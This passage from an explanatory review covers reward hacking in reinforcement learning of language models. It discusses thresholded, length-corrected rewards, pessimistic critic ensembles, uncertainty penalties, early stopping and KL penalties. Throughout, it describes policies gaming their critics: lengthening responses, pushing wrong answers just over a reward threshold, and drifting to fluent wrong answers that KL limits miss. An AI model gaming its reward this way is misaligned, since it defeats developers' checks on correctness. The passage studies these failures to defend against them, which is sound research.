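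Correcting scores separately for correct and wrong attempts preserves the differences that reflect accuracy. In a larger sample, the average score fell from 0.88 among the shortest attempts to 0.13 among those at the token limit, but accuracy also fell, from 0.92 to 0.14. A correction based on the overall averages would have removed these differences along with the bias.

The verifier had marked 53.5 per cent of the same 512 attempts correct, so Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5215, which 53.5 per cent of their corrected scores exceed. Every attempt above the threshold earns the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by raising a score from 0.60 to 0.95, through length or any other means. The reward also can't exceed 1, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

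The threshold seems to matter more than the correction. Without a threshold, a correction strength of 56 per cent was enough to make the policy lengthen its responses by a third. The final reward had a correction strength of 91 per cent but included the threshold, and response length stayed within 13 per cent of its starting value.

The correction also lowered the critic's pooled AUC from 0.959 to 0.941, and it did not fully remove the correlation between score and length. That correlation weakened from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct attempts, but it changed from −0.32 to +0.22 among wrong ones, so longer wrong attempts now tend to score higher than shorter ones.

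The policy still has an incentive to lift attempts just over the threshold. Near the threshold, this incentive is stronger than under an uncapped reward, because a wrong attempt with a corrected score of 0.50 needs only 0.03 more to gain a full point. The correction also adjusts only for length, not for other habits that the critic overrates.

The correction has to be fitted to the training conditions. When Li and colleagues lowered the token limit from 5,120 to 4,096, they refitted the correction on another 512 marked attempts, but short attempts still scored 0.049 higher than long ones with the same outcome. They multiplied the correction by 1.7 to remove the difference. The resulting reward agreed with the verifier on 90.6 per cent of the new sample, compared with 93.4 per cent for the original.

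### Pessimistic scores

A pessimistic score is lower when the critic's estimate is uncertain. One way to compute it is to train several critics from different random starting weights and take their lowest score. Suppose three critics give a correct solution to the counting problem 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, and a wrong one 0.84, 0.45 and 0.30. The first critic scores the wrong solution higher, but the correct solution ranks first because its lowest score is 0.58 and the wrong one's is 0.30.

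Using the lowest score from several critics works when the critics make different mistakes. Critics trained on the same marked attempts can learn the same bias, and if they all favour short solutions, the lowest score will too. Two 2023 studies found that such ensembles help against overoptimization, but according to the title of one, listed in the references of *HARVE* (2026), they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *PIRA* (2025) also describes their protection as partial. The method also works without a separate critic. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives a reward from each of several trained policies and optimizes the lowest.

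The safeguard in the sepsis study is an ensemble of this kind, with three critics that each have two outputs for the value of a treatment. Pei and colleagues average each output across the critics and use the lower average. They also prefer treatments on which the two averages nearly agree, using a cutoff that three quarters of the recorded decisions in a validation set would pass. Adding this preference reduced the estimated value from an impossible 1.022 to 0.881 and narrowed the interval. The estimate from a second method hardly changed, from 0.678 to 0.685. The preference therefore made the evaluation steadier, with little sign that it improved the treatments.

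A single reward model can also be used to estimate uncertainty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts badly on unusual text, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. They tested the method, which needs no correctness labels, by choosing among up to 512 solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

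| Selection by | Peak accuracy (%) | Accuracy with 512 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| Reward model minus the penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |

The penalty removed most of the decline. But choosing the most ordinary solution and ignoring the reward model worked almost as well as combining the reward model with the penalty, and it worked better on two harder collections. The reward model was evidently weak, so the experiment provides little evidence about adding pessimism to a good critic. Preferring ordinary solutions may have the same drawback as majority voting, because a common mistake also looks ordinary.

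Yu and colleagues tested the penalized scores only for selection and didn't train a policy on them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a related penalty during training. It reduces the reward for responses whose features lie in directions along which the starting model's responses vary little, where the reward model has had little to learn from. The derivation shows that this amounts to optimizing a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

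### Stopping before the decline

Early stopping limits how long the policy has to learn to exploit the critic. Developers regularly test the policy on problems with known answers, save a checkpoint at each test, and keep the last one saved before accuracy began to fall.

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) relies on early stopping. Every label-free method in the study eventually collapsed on the validation problems, so the researchers stopped each run at its peak and tested that version. With two Qwen3 models, the best label-free method beat training with true labels. Llama 3.1 8B got worse from the start with every label-free method, so early stopping could not help. These methods take their reward from the policy itself rather than from a pretrained critic, but the uncapped RFPO runs also improved and then got worse.

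The test has to be large enough to detect a decline. Li and colleagues used 30 AIME problems with eight attempts at each. At an accuracy of 25 per cent, its standard error can be as high as 2.8 points. A test this size can detect the fall from 29.2 to 16.2 per cent in the run that restated its answers, but not a loss of one or two points. With 300 problems, the standard error would be at most 0.9 points.

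A run's best test score is partly luck, so final accuracy has to be measured on a separate set of problems. The test should also allow as many tokens as the policy will have in actual use, because the run limited to 1,024 tokens seemed to improve when tested under that limit.

### Fluent text and correct answers

Suppose a policy answers the counting problem with 400 in 60 per cent of its solutions and 301 in the rest, and the critic mistakenly prefers 301. Best-of-eight selection then returns 301 about 98 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the original policy, measured on the answers alone, is only 0.82, which is within the bound of 1.2. Every selected solution is still fluent, because the original policy wrote it.

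A KL penalty has the same limitation. It heavily penalises gibberish. In the search by Kwa and colleagues, writing one improbable sequence 1 per cent of the time produced a divergence of 13. Switching from a right answer to a plausible wrong one produces far less divergence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found this pattern in training by majority vote, where the collapse was concentrated in the few tokens that state the answer. Leaving those tokens out of the updates prevented the collapse, while baselines that added a model for scoring the reasoning steps also collapsed quickly. Averaging KL divergence over thousands of tokens could hide a change confined to the answer.

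Small updates and pessimism about unusual text also mostly protect fluency. They can improve accuracy indirectly, by keeping the policy where the critic's ranking is more reliable, but they can't correct a critic that confidently scores 301 above the right answer. Correcting it requires information about which answers are right. RFPO's threshold uses a little, from 512 marked attempts by the starting policy, and early stopping uses more at each test. Neither changes the critic's ranking, so a wrong solution that scores above the threshold still gets the full reward, and a held-out test detects the damage only after accuracy has started to fall.
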